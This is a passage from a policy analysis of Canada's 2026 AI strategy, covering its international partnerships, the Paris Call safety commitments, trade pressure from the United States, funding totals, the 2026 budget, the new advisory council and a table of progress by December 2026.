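Open models may also compete with the companies the government is trying to build up. A department that can run a good free model has less reason to pay Cohere, although it may still pay for installation and support.

### Eleven agreements or twelve

The government gives two counts of its international AI partnerships. In the strategy, ISED writes that 11 of the 20 economic and defence partnerships Canada signed in the past year deal explicitly with AI. On the same day, the Prime Minister's Office counted 12 partners since March 2025. Seven are in Europe: the United Kingdom, Germany, Spain, Sweden, Norway, Finland and the European Union. The other five are India, Australia and three Gulf states, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

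Neither ISED nor the Prime Minister's Office explains the difference. Australia and India share one three-way partnership with Canada, so 12 partners could have produced 11 agreements. But the lists also name different countries. ISED describes cooperation with France and Japan, which the Prime Minister's Office leaves out, and doesn't mention Spain or Sweden.

What the partners promised matters more than the count. The table includes later agreements as well as those in the strategy.

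| Type | Agreement | What Canada or its partner has committed to |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | United Kingdom, renewed October 2026 | Regular exchanges on new models and risks. Joint evaluations are only to be explored |
| Infrastructure | EuroHPC, the European supercomputer program, October 2026 | Access to European machines for Canada as a member |
| Investment | LawZero, with Germany, September 2026 | Up to $300 million |
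| Investment | NATO Innovation Fund, November 2026 | €64.59 million from Canada |
| Investment | UAE | Investment in Canadian data infrastructure and AI, with no projects named in the strategy |
| Trade and industry | Australia and India | Trade missions and matching of companies, still being formalized in June |
| Trade and industry | Qatar and Saudi Arabia | Cooperation on AI and technology, with no sums or deadlines in the strategy |

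The British agreement is the most detailed on safety. The two governments will work on standards that both can recognize and will share sensitive information through Five Eyes intelligence channels, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. That could help Canada learn about a dangerous model before its own institute has tested it. But the agreement doesn't specify a number of joint tests, and it can't give Canada access to models that a developer has withheld from Britain.

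EuroHPC pools European and national money to buy supercomputers. Canada became its 39th participating state on October 30, according to EuroHPC JU's *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2026). Canadian researchers can therefore seek time on European machines while they wait for the public supercomputer at home. Europe controls those machines, so they add capacity but don't meet Canada's own test of sovereignty.

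The NATO Innovation Fund invests in young companies, in AI and other fields, whose technology has defence and security uses. Canada is the 25th ally to join, and the Business Development Bank of Canada will manage its contribution, according to *Canada joins the NATO Innovation Fund, its 25th ally, with €64.6m* (Dina, 2026).

The firmest commitments came after the strategy's release, and most of them involve Europe. The dozen earlier agreements may have helped bring them about, but signing those agreements was not much of an achievement in itself.

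### The Gulf partnerships

ISED describes the Sovereign Technology Alliance as "a coalition of aligned democracies", which is accurate so far. It also says that Canada's agreements will bring democratic accountability to the AI of the future. That claim is harder to support for the sixth pillar as a whole, which presents all these agreements as work with "trusted partners". ISED's list of partners includes Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which are not members of the alliance and where citizens can't vote their rulers out.

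Canada has particular reason to worry about surveillance. In 2018 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found spyware on the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident living in Quebec, and linked it to Saudi Arabia. A Canadian system that searches large numbers of messages could help a bank find fraud or a security service find critics. Export controls can block some sales of such systems, but general-purpose software is hard to control once a customer has it.

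Foreign investment in Canadian data infrastructure raises a question of sovereignty. The government gives its highest computing subsidy only to companies that use Canadian-owned providers, but it also welcomes investment in data infrastructure by the UAE's state funds. A fund with a small stake and no board seat would have little influence over a data centre, but a majority owner could decide who gets capacity during a shortage.

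The case for these deals is mainly financial. In November 2025, Carney announced that the UAE planned to invest $70 billion in Canada across several industries, an amount that few democratic allies could offer. Refusing it might leave Canada more dependent on American capital. The government could take the money and still be consistent if it limited foreign states' voting rights in data centres and checked AI exports for likely use in repression. The government would also be more accurate if it called these agreements commercial and stopped crediting them with spreading democratic values.

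### Child safety at the Évian summit

Carney went to the G7 summit in Évian, France, in June 2026, a few days after his government introduced Bill C-34, which would set a minimum age for social media. Canada and its partners were seeking agreement on online harms, but Canadian officials did not expect the leaders to agree on regulation. The officials said G7 members had different views of the "proper role of government regulation" (Le Couteur, 2026, *Canada not expecting traditional joint communique after G7 leaders meet in France*).

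Technology ministers had already agreed on most of what was possible. CP24 (2026) reported that in late May they adopted principles on age verification, illegal content and building protections for minors into services from the start. The United States resisted language on AI's environmental impact, and the ministers' final text covers only AI's energy consumption.

On June 17 the leaders endorsed those principles in the G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026), which defines minors as people under 18. MLex's *G7 leaders call for prioritization of online safety for children* (2026) reports that Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea supported the call, and that it suggests stronger parental controls and age-appropriate default settings. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the leaders also say they want common methods for assessing how AI models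 affect children. They told ministers to report on progress by the end of the year, according to *G7, Kenya, and partners call for safer digital spaces for minors* in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard.

Canada obtained a shared statement of aims that, unlike the duties in C-34, platforms don't have to obey. The statement may still be useful to the Canadian government. The United States endorsed its principles, which include age verification, so it would be a little harder for the US government to argue that Canada's age checks are simply an attack on American companies.

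### The Paris Call

In November, Canada signed a broader declaration on the risks of advanced AI. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies that signed on November 9, including Anthropic, Cohere and OpenAI. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google, Meta or Canada's main AI ally, Germany.

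The signatories promise to:

- develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models, including for the risk that people lose control of them
- publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format
- share information about serious incidents and offer whistleblowers a confidential channel
- in the case of developers, build in ways to shut down models under their control, including during training

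Many of the declaration's promises are worded loosely enough to let signatories back out. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks effective enforcement.

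The signatories also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognized. This promise has little effect in Canada for now, because no Canadian authority has set binding safety standards for advanced models. Parliament could give it some force by assigning a regulator to set them. The government could act on two other promises without a new law, by having its safety institute publish evaluations in the agreed format and by opening a channel for whistleblowers. Protecting whistleblowers from dismissal or lawsuits would probably require legislation.

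### Trade pressure from the United States

Canada's alliances don't free it from pressure by the United States, which bought about three-quarters of its goods exports in 2024. Germany, Canada's largest trading partner in the European Union, bought roughly 1 percent. A US tariff threat can therefore outweigh almost anything Germany could offer.

The clearest example of American pressure came before the strategy, in June 2025, when Canada was about to start collecting a 3 percent tax on large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users. President Donald Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on June 27, and two days later Ottawa announced it would cancel the tax. In August, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered unfair to American companies. The threat to limit chip exports is especially serious for Canada,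 which plans to fill its sovereign data centres with American-designed chips. heise online describes the Canadian-German partnership as partly a response to such pressure.

American demands also cover existing Canadian laws. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, told Congress that Canada's Online Streaming Act and Online News Act were among the problems to resolve in the review of the North American trade agreement, due in July 2026. The first law makes streaming services support Canadian content, and the second makes large platforms pay news publishers. Greer spoke before Canada introduced C-34 and C-36, so his list is not evidence that the US has demanded changes to either bill. But C-34 would also impose costs on large platforms, most of which are American.

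The trade agreement's digital chapter already generally forbids Canada to require American companies to locate their servers in the country as a condition of doing business there. Ottawa couldn't easily order every private retailer to keep customer data on Canadian servers, but it can choose Canadian providers for its own data, because the chapter doesn't apply to government purchasing. This is one reason to build sovereign computing through contracts and subsidies instead of a general ban on foreign cloud services.

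The chapter also generally bars Canada from requiring American developers to hand over their source code before selling software in Canada, though a regulator can request it for a specific investigation. A law on testing AI models would be less likely to break this rule if it required developers to give evaluators access to the model but not the code. It would also be easier to defend if it applied to Cohere on the same terms as OpenAI.

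## Money, timetable and oversight

Canada's new laws, safety tests, data centres and alliances all need money, staff and someone to check the results. AI for All contains about $2.4 billion in new money, or $2.9 billion including loans from a federal bank, but no yearly budget. By December 2026, the government had started many of the main programs but finished very few.

### How a promise becomes a program

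The government can't spend the money in a federal budget until Parliament approves it, either in a law that carries out parts of the budget or in its regular votes on departments' funds. The government presented its 2025 budget on November 4. Three months later, the finance minister was still answering a House of Commons committee's questions about Bill C-15, which would put parts of the budget into law, according to the Government of Canada's *Briefing binder created for the Minister of Finance and National Revenue* (2026).

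A department then takes charge of each program. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that controls spending, usually has to approve the terms, such as who may apply and how much each applicant can get. The department publishes the rules, invites applications, chooses among them and signs contracts. It reports to Parliament every year on its spending and results, and the Auditor General can examine how well it managed the program.

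The Compute Access Fund, which subsidizes companies' computing bills, is a good example of how long this can take. Most of these dates come from Riehl:

- **April 2024:** The federal budget sets aside up to $300 million.
- **March 2025:** The government launches the fund.
- **July 2025:** The first call for proposals closes.
- **May 2026:** The government announces $66 million for 44 companies.
- **November 2026:** It announces more than $52 million for another 45.

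The first companies therefore got their answer about 25 months after the budget. If a program Carney announced in June 2026 took as long, its first recipients would get theirs in July 2028. Existing programs can move faster. The government reopened this fund to applicants less than six months after promising it another $700 million.

Deals with a single company can be even quicker. Carney announced the investment of up to $1.6 billion in Cohere less than five months after he launched the strategy. But when a deal is negotiated privately, other companies can't apply and outsiders can't read the rules beforehand.

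### What the strategy costs

The table lists the federal sums in ISED's strategy. "New" means that ISED does not attribute the money to an earlier budget or commitment.

| Commitment | Millions of dollars | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|
| Compute Access Fund | 700 | New |
| Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative | 500 | New |
| Canadian Tech Growth Fund | 500 | New, partly for buying shares |
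| Health mission | 200 | New |
| Commercialization at the national AI institutes | 130 | New |
| Health Sector Data Space | 100 | New |
| VITAL hospital data platform | 100 | New |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 50 | New |
| Creative Technology Program | 50 | New |
| CanCode | 30 | New |
| **Total without loans** | **2,360** | |
| LIFT, from the Business Development Bank of Canada (BDC) | 500 | Loans |
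| **Total with loans** | **2,860** | |
| Computing infrastructure | More than 2,000 | Earlier, mainly the 2024 budget |
| Venture capital | 1,750 | Earlier, 2025 budget |
| Attracting talent from abroad | 1,700 | Earlier, 2025 budget |
| Elevate IP and IP Assist | 159 | Earlier, 2025 budget |
| Job Bank | 50 | Earlier, 2025 budget |
| Amii's training for energy workers | 9 | Earlier, September 2025 |
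| **Total of earlier money** | **About 5,670** | |

For every new dollar, the strategy mentions about $2.40 that the government had already announced. Some of that older money is only loosely connected to AI. The talent program, for example, is a broader effort, and ISED says its own measures will "complement" it.

Older funding can still pay for new work, but the government can't count it as a new response to the problems it described in June 2026. Of the $159 million for intellectual property, $84.4 million extends Elevate IP over four years starting in 2026–27, according to the law firm Miller Thomson, so companies are only beginning to benefit. The supercomputer also relies on older funding, from the 2024 and 2025 budgets, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (2026).

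The older computing funding is also behind schedule. The OECD's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* (2026) describes it as a $2 billion commitment over five years from 2024–25. More than half of that period has passed, and the government does not appear to have chosen anyone to build the supercomputer.

### Why the totals differ

The Prime Minister's Office's launch release gave a five-year horizon for the strategy but no total cost. A government spokesperson put the new and expanded funding at $2.3 billion, according to a news story on the website of FIPA, a British Columbia group that works on privacy and access to information. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* gives the same figure. iPhone in Canada's *Behind Ottawa’s New $2.9 Billion AI Bet* (2026) gives a higher figure.

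The BDC loans explain most of the difference. The new items add up to $2.86 billion, which rounds to $2.9 billion, but the total is $2.36 billion without the loans. Also leaving out the $30 million for CanCode, perhaps because the program already existed, would give $2.33 billion and match the spokesperson's figure. The government has not published its calculation in the strategy, so the CanCode explanation is a guess.

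It makes sense to list the loans separately. If BDC lends $500 million to small businesses and they repay 95 percent of it, the loss is $25 million before interest. A grant program of the same size costs the full $500 million. The cost of the Tech Growth Fund depends on how its investments perform, because the government could later sell its shares at a profit or lose everything it paid for them.

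The two health data projects together cost $200 million, as much as the health mission, so ISED could have counted the same money twice. That seems unlikely, because removing $200 million would lower the total without loans to $2.16 billion, well below the official figure.

ISED's strategy gives no dollar figure for several promises, including the certification program, the shared library of open-source AI, the AI agents for students and the increase in Canada CIFAR AI Chairs from 130 to nearly 200. Even at $5 a month per student, the agents alone would cost more than $600 million over five years, about a quarter of all the new money.

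All these totals come from the government or from adding up its announcements. The Parliamentary Budget Officer, who gives Parliament independent cost estimates, could produce a more reliable total. An estimate would be most useful for the promises with no dollar figure, and for the loans and shares, whose final cost depends on how the companies perform.

Even $2.36 billion is more than five times the $443.8 million the government committed to the previous AI strategy in 2021. Spread evenly over five years, it would be about $470 million a year. But ISED does not specify the period for most items, so the actual annual amount could differ.

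### The 2026 budget

The November 5, 2026 budget was the first after the launch. It proposed $142.1 billion in new spending across the whole government, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CanCon, espionage and Trudeau's archives* (2026).

The largest AI item was $1 billion for the government's own operations. Pringle (2026), in *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service*, describes it as money for departments to adopt AI. Osborne (2026) of the Canadian Shield Institute, in *Did the budget forget the internet… again?*, describes it more broadly, as a Government Transformation Fund to speed up information technology projects. She found no further details of what the fund would pay for, so some of the money could go to replacing old software that has little to do with AI.

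A new federal body, Digital Transformation Canada, will run the fund. This body appears to be the strategy's Office of Digital Transformation or its successor. The budget also provides $21.8 million for a fellowship to recruit experts for the body, which is probably the strategy's Prime Minister's Innovation Fellows Program. Pringle notes that the government is on pace to shrink the public service by 10 percent by 2029. ISED promised in the strategy that AI would support public servants by reducing their paperwork, but departments losing staff may have to use it to replace the workers they lose.

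For AI companies, the main item was the pledge of 500 megawatts of Canadian-controlled computing capacity. Scott reports that the government has used similar guarantees and purchase agreements for carbon capture and mining projects. Sean Mullin, the former economic adviser who helped design the earlier $2 billion program, told him the target was reasonable, though it might meet only a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029. The pledge can't simply be added to the sums in the strategy, because the cost of the guarantees depends on future demand.

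Tax relief for founders and investors drew more attention. Soltys (2026) reports in *Canada to implement QSBS-style tax incentive and ‘level playing field’ with US* that technology companies and venture capitalists had asked for the Canada Growth Incentive. It resembles the American rule for "qualified small business stock", which lets people who sell shares in certain young companies avoid federal tax on much or all of the gain. McIntyre (2026), in *Tech CEOs and investors get big tax breaks in a Liberal budget*, also describes the incentive as an answer to the American program.

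The incentive is related to the Department of Finance's review of ways to encourage reinvestment in AI start-ups, one of the strategy's few promises with a deadline. A tax break on gains only partly encourages reinvestment. If a founder makes $4 million selling her company, an exemption leaves her more money to invest in other start-ups, but she could also spend it on a house. A rule that postponed the tax only if she reinvested would be closer to what ISED described.

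The budget also funds digital regulation and AI governance, according to NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre* (2026). The budget chapter *A safe and sovereign Canada* (2026) lists safer online spaces and the protection of children among the new measures. This funding could matter more than its size suggests, because the privacy and online safety bills both depend on a regulator that doesn't exist yet.

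The biggest AI commitments since June are therefore outside the strategy. The Cohere investment and the Government Transformation Fund could together come to $2.6 billion, more than all the new money in AI for All excluding loans. Five months after the strategy's release, its total was already a poor measure of federal spending on AI.

### Criticism of the missing timelines

On launch day, *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (Baxter, 2026) called the strategy a high-level document "light on timelines and details". Global News listed timelines and the effects on jobs among the strategy's omissions.

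The Conservatives focused on safety and jobs. One of their members told Global News that the promised safety and security were "nowhere to be found in the documents". She also doubted the promise of 90,000 jobs for young people, because Canada had lost more than 112,000 jobs since January. The two numbers aren't comparable, as many of the 90,000 are temporary placements, but she had reason to doubt how many would be new.

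Avi Lewis, leader of the left-wing New Democratic Party, said, "Before rushing ahead, with no brakes, we need a robust regulatory framework." He wanted strong rules to protect workers, young people, privacy, and water and energy supplies. The online safety and privacy bills that followed address some of these concerns, but neither covers water or energy, and they do little for most workers.

Technology companies were more positive about the strategy but also wanted details, according to *Tech industry hopeful about AI strategy but longing for more details* (Deschamps, 2026). They said its success would depend on how Carney carried it out. Laurent Carbonneau of the Council of Canadian Innovators, a business group, found the strategy's priorities broad and saw no clear road map for turning Canadian AI companies into global competitors.

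The law professor Geist wrote that spending money was the easy part and that the government had put off many of the hard policy choices. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy promises to protect citizens* reported that critics thought the strategy's protections still lacked strong enforcement.

ISED wrote in the strategy that the way it carries out the plan "must adapt as the world changes" and that AI is moving faster than any strategy can anticipate. That is a good reason not to decide in 2026 which AI models the safety institute will test in 2030. It doesn't explain why the certification program has no start date or why the health mission has no target, since the government could set these now and explain any later changes.

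Most of the dates ISED set are distant. The targets for jobs and the supercomputer are set for 2031, and the one for business adoption is set for 2034. Only two of the more than 50 key actions under the six pillars have their own deadlines: the data centre partnerships, which have a 2030 target, and the review of reinvestment incentives. Voters will have little to check before the next federal election, due by 2029.

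ISED has promised to keep updating the plan but has not scheduled a review or regular progress reports. An annual table of each program's budget, spending and results would cost very little and address much of the criticism.

### The National Council on Artificial Intelligence

On October 2, 2026, Carney launched a council to advise on the strategy. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names 13 members:

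- **Research and AI policy:** Ajay Agrawal, Yoshua Bengio, Sanja Fidler, Gillian Hadfield and Valérie Pisano
- **Business and investment:** John Graham, Jordan Jacobs, Eric Lamarre, Louis Vachon, Michelle Zatlyn and Patrick Pichette, who sits *ex officio*, meaning by virtue of another post
- **Government:** Senator Thomas Pitfield and Jody Thomas, a former national security adviser

The grouping is approximate because several members have worked in more than one of these fields. Agrawal and Pichette also sat on the task force that advised Solomon in 2025.

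The council will advise on how the strategy should develop, including faster adoption, national champions and Canadian-controlled infrastructure. Its mandate also covers AI safety and the protection of democracy, and it can propose new AI missions. A small team in the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister, will support the council, giving its members a more direct route to Carney than the task force had. Ministers and departments remain responsible for making and carrying out decisions, so Parliament should question the minister about any delay to the supercomputer.

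No union leader sits on the council, and the announcement doesn't mention labour among the groups the council will bring together. Unions have a separate council with Solomon, but this one will discuss which industries get the next AI mission, a choice that could affect thousands of jobs.

Some members also have a stake in the subject. Pichette's firm has invested in Cohere, and Bengio's LawZero and Pisano's Mila receive federal money. It would be hard to find experts in Canadian AI without such ties, and Bengio's knowledge of severe risks is a good reason to include him. But because the government calls the council's advice independent, the government should publish members' interests and require them to leave discussions that affect their own organizations.

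On November 19, Solomon and Marc Miller, the culture minister, named the 14 members of a separate council on AI and culture. The council gives the cultural sector a regular way to press both ministers for consent and payment when companies train AI on creative work. The strategy does not promise either. Like the other two councils, this one can only advise, and a right to payment would probably require a change to copyright law.

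### Progress by December 2026

Few commitments in a five-year plan could be complete after six months. The two closest to completion were modest. ISED promised to create a literacy initiative, which it has launched, and the Department of Finance only had to "explore" reinvestment incentives.

The Government of Canada's *International Engagement on Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing note for ministers, names Norway and Finland as potential partners in the Sovereign Technology Alliance, but talks with them don't make them members. Progress on the three $500 million programs is unclear. MobileSyrup's *Federal government announces $500 million round of AI funding* (2026) reported on October 15 that Solomon had announced that amount for AI investment. LIFT, the regional initiative and the Tech Growth Fund each have a $500 million budget, so the amount alone doesn't identify the program.

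In the table, "begun" means the government has introduced a bill, committed money, opened applications or taken a similar step. "Unclear" means only that progress has not been confirmed, since departments often work on a program for months before announcing it.

| Commitment | Status | Latest known step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Literacy Initiative | Largely delivered | Launched in September, with open public access to follow | ISED |
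| Review of reinvestment incentives | Probably delivered | Canada Growth Incentive in the 2026 budget | Soltys |
| Consumer privacy law | Begun | Bill C-36 still undecided in September | Rijo |
| Online safety law | Begun | Bill C-34 in committee | MediaPolicy.ca |
| AI in federal departments | Begun | $1 billion fund in the 2026 budget | Pringle |
| Innovation Fellows | Probably begun | $21.8 million for a fellowship | Osborne |
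| Public supercomputer | Begun | Applications opened in April and closed in June | Government of Canada |
| Compute Access Fund expansion | Begun | New call for health and life sciences companies | Riehl |
| Large data centres | Begun | 500-megawatt pledge, with details in development | Scott |
| Federal stakes in AI companies | Begun | Up to $1.6 billion for Cohere | Prime Minister of Canada |
| Research on safer AI models | Begun | Up to $300 million for LawZero, with Germany | LawZero |
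| Larger Sovereign Technology Alliance | Begun | Exchanges with potential partners | Government of Canada |
| Measuring AI's effects | Begun | First business statistics due in 2027 | Future of Good |
| LIFT, regional initiative and Tech Growth Fund | Unclear | $500 million announced in October, program uncertain | MobileSyrup |
| Health mission and health data projects | Unclear | $400 million promised in June | ISED |
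| Extra money for the AI Safety Institute | Unclear | $50 million promised in June | ISED |
| Trusted AI certification | Unclear | Promised in June, with no start date | ISED |
| AI agents for students | Unclear | Promised in June, with no start date | ISED |
| Creative Technology Program | Unclear | $50 million promised in June | ISED |
| Up to 90,000 jobs and placements | Unclear | Promised by 2031 | ISED |
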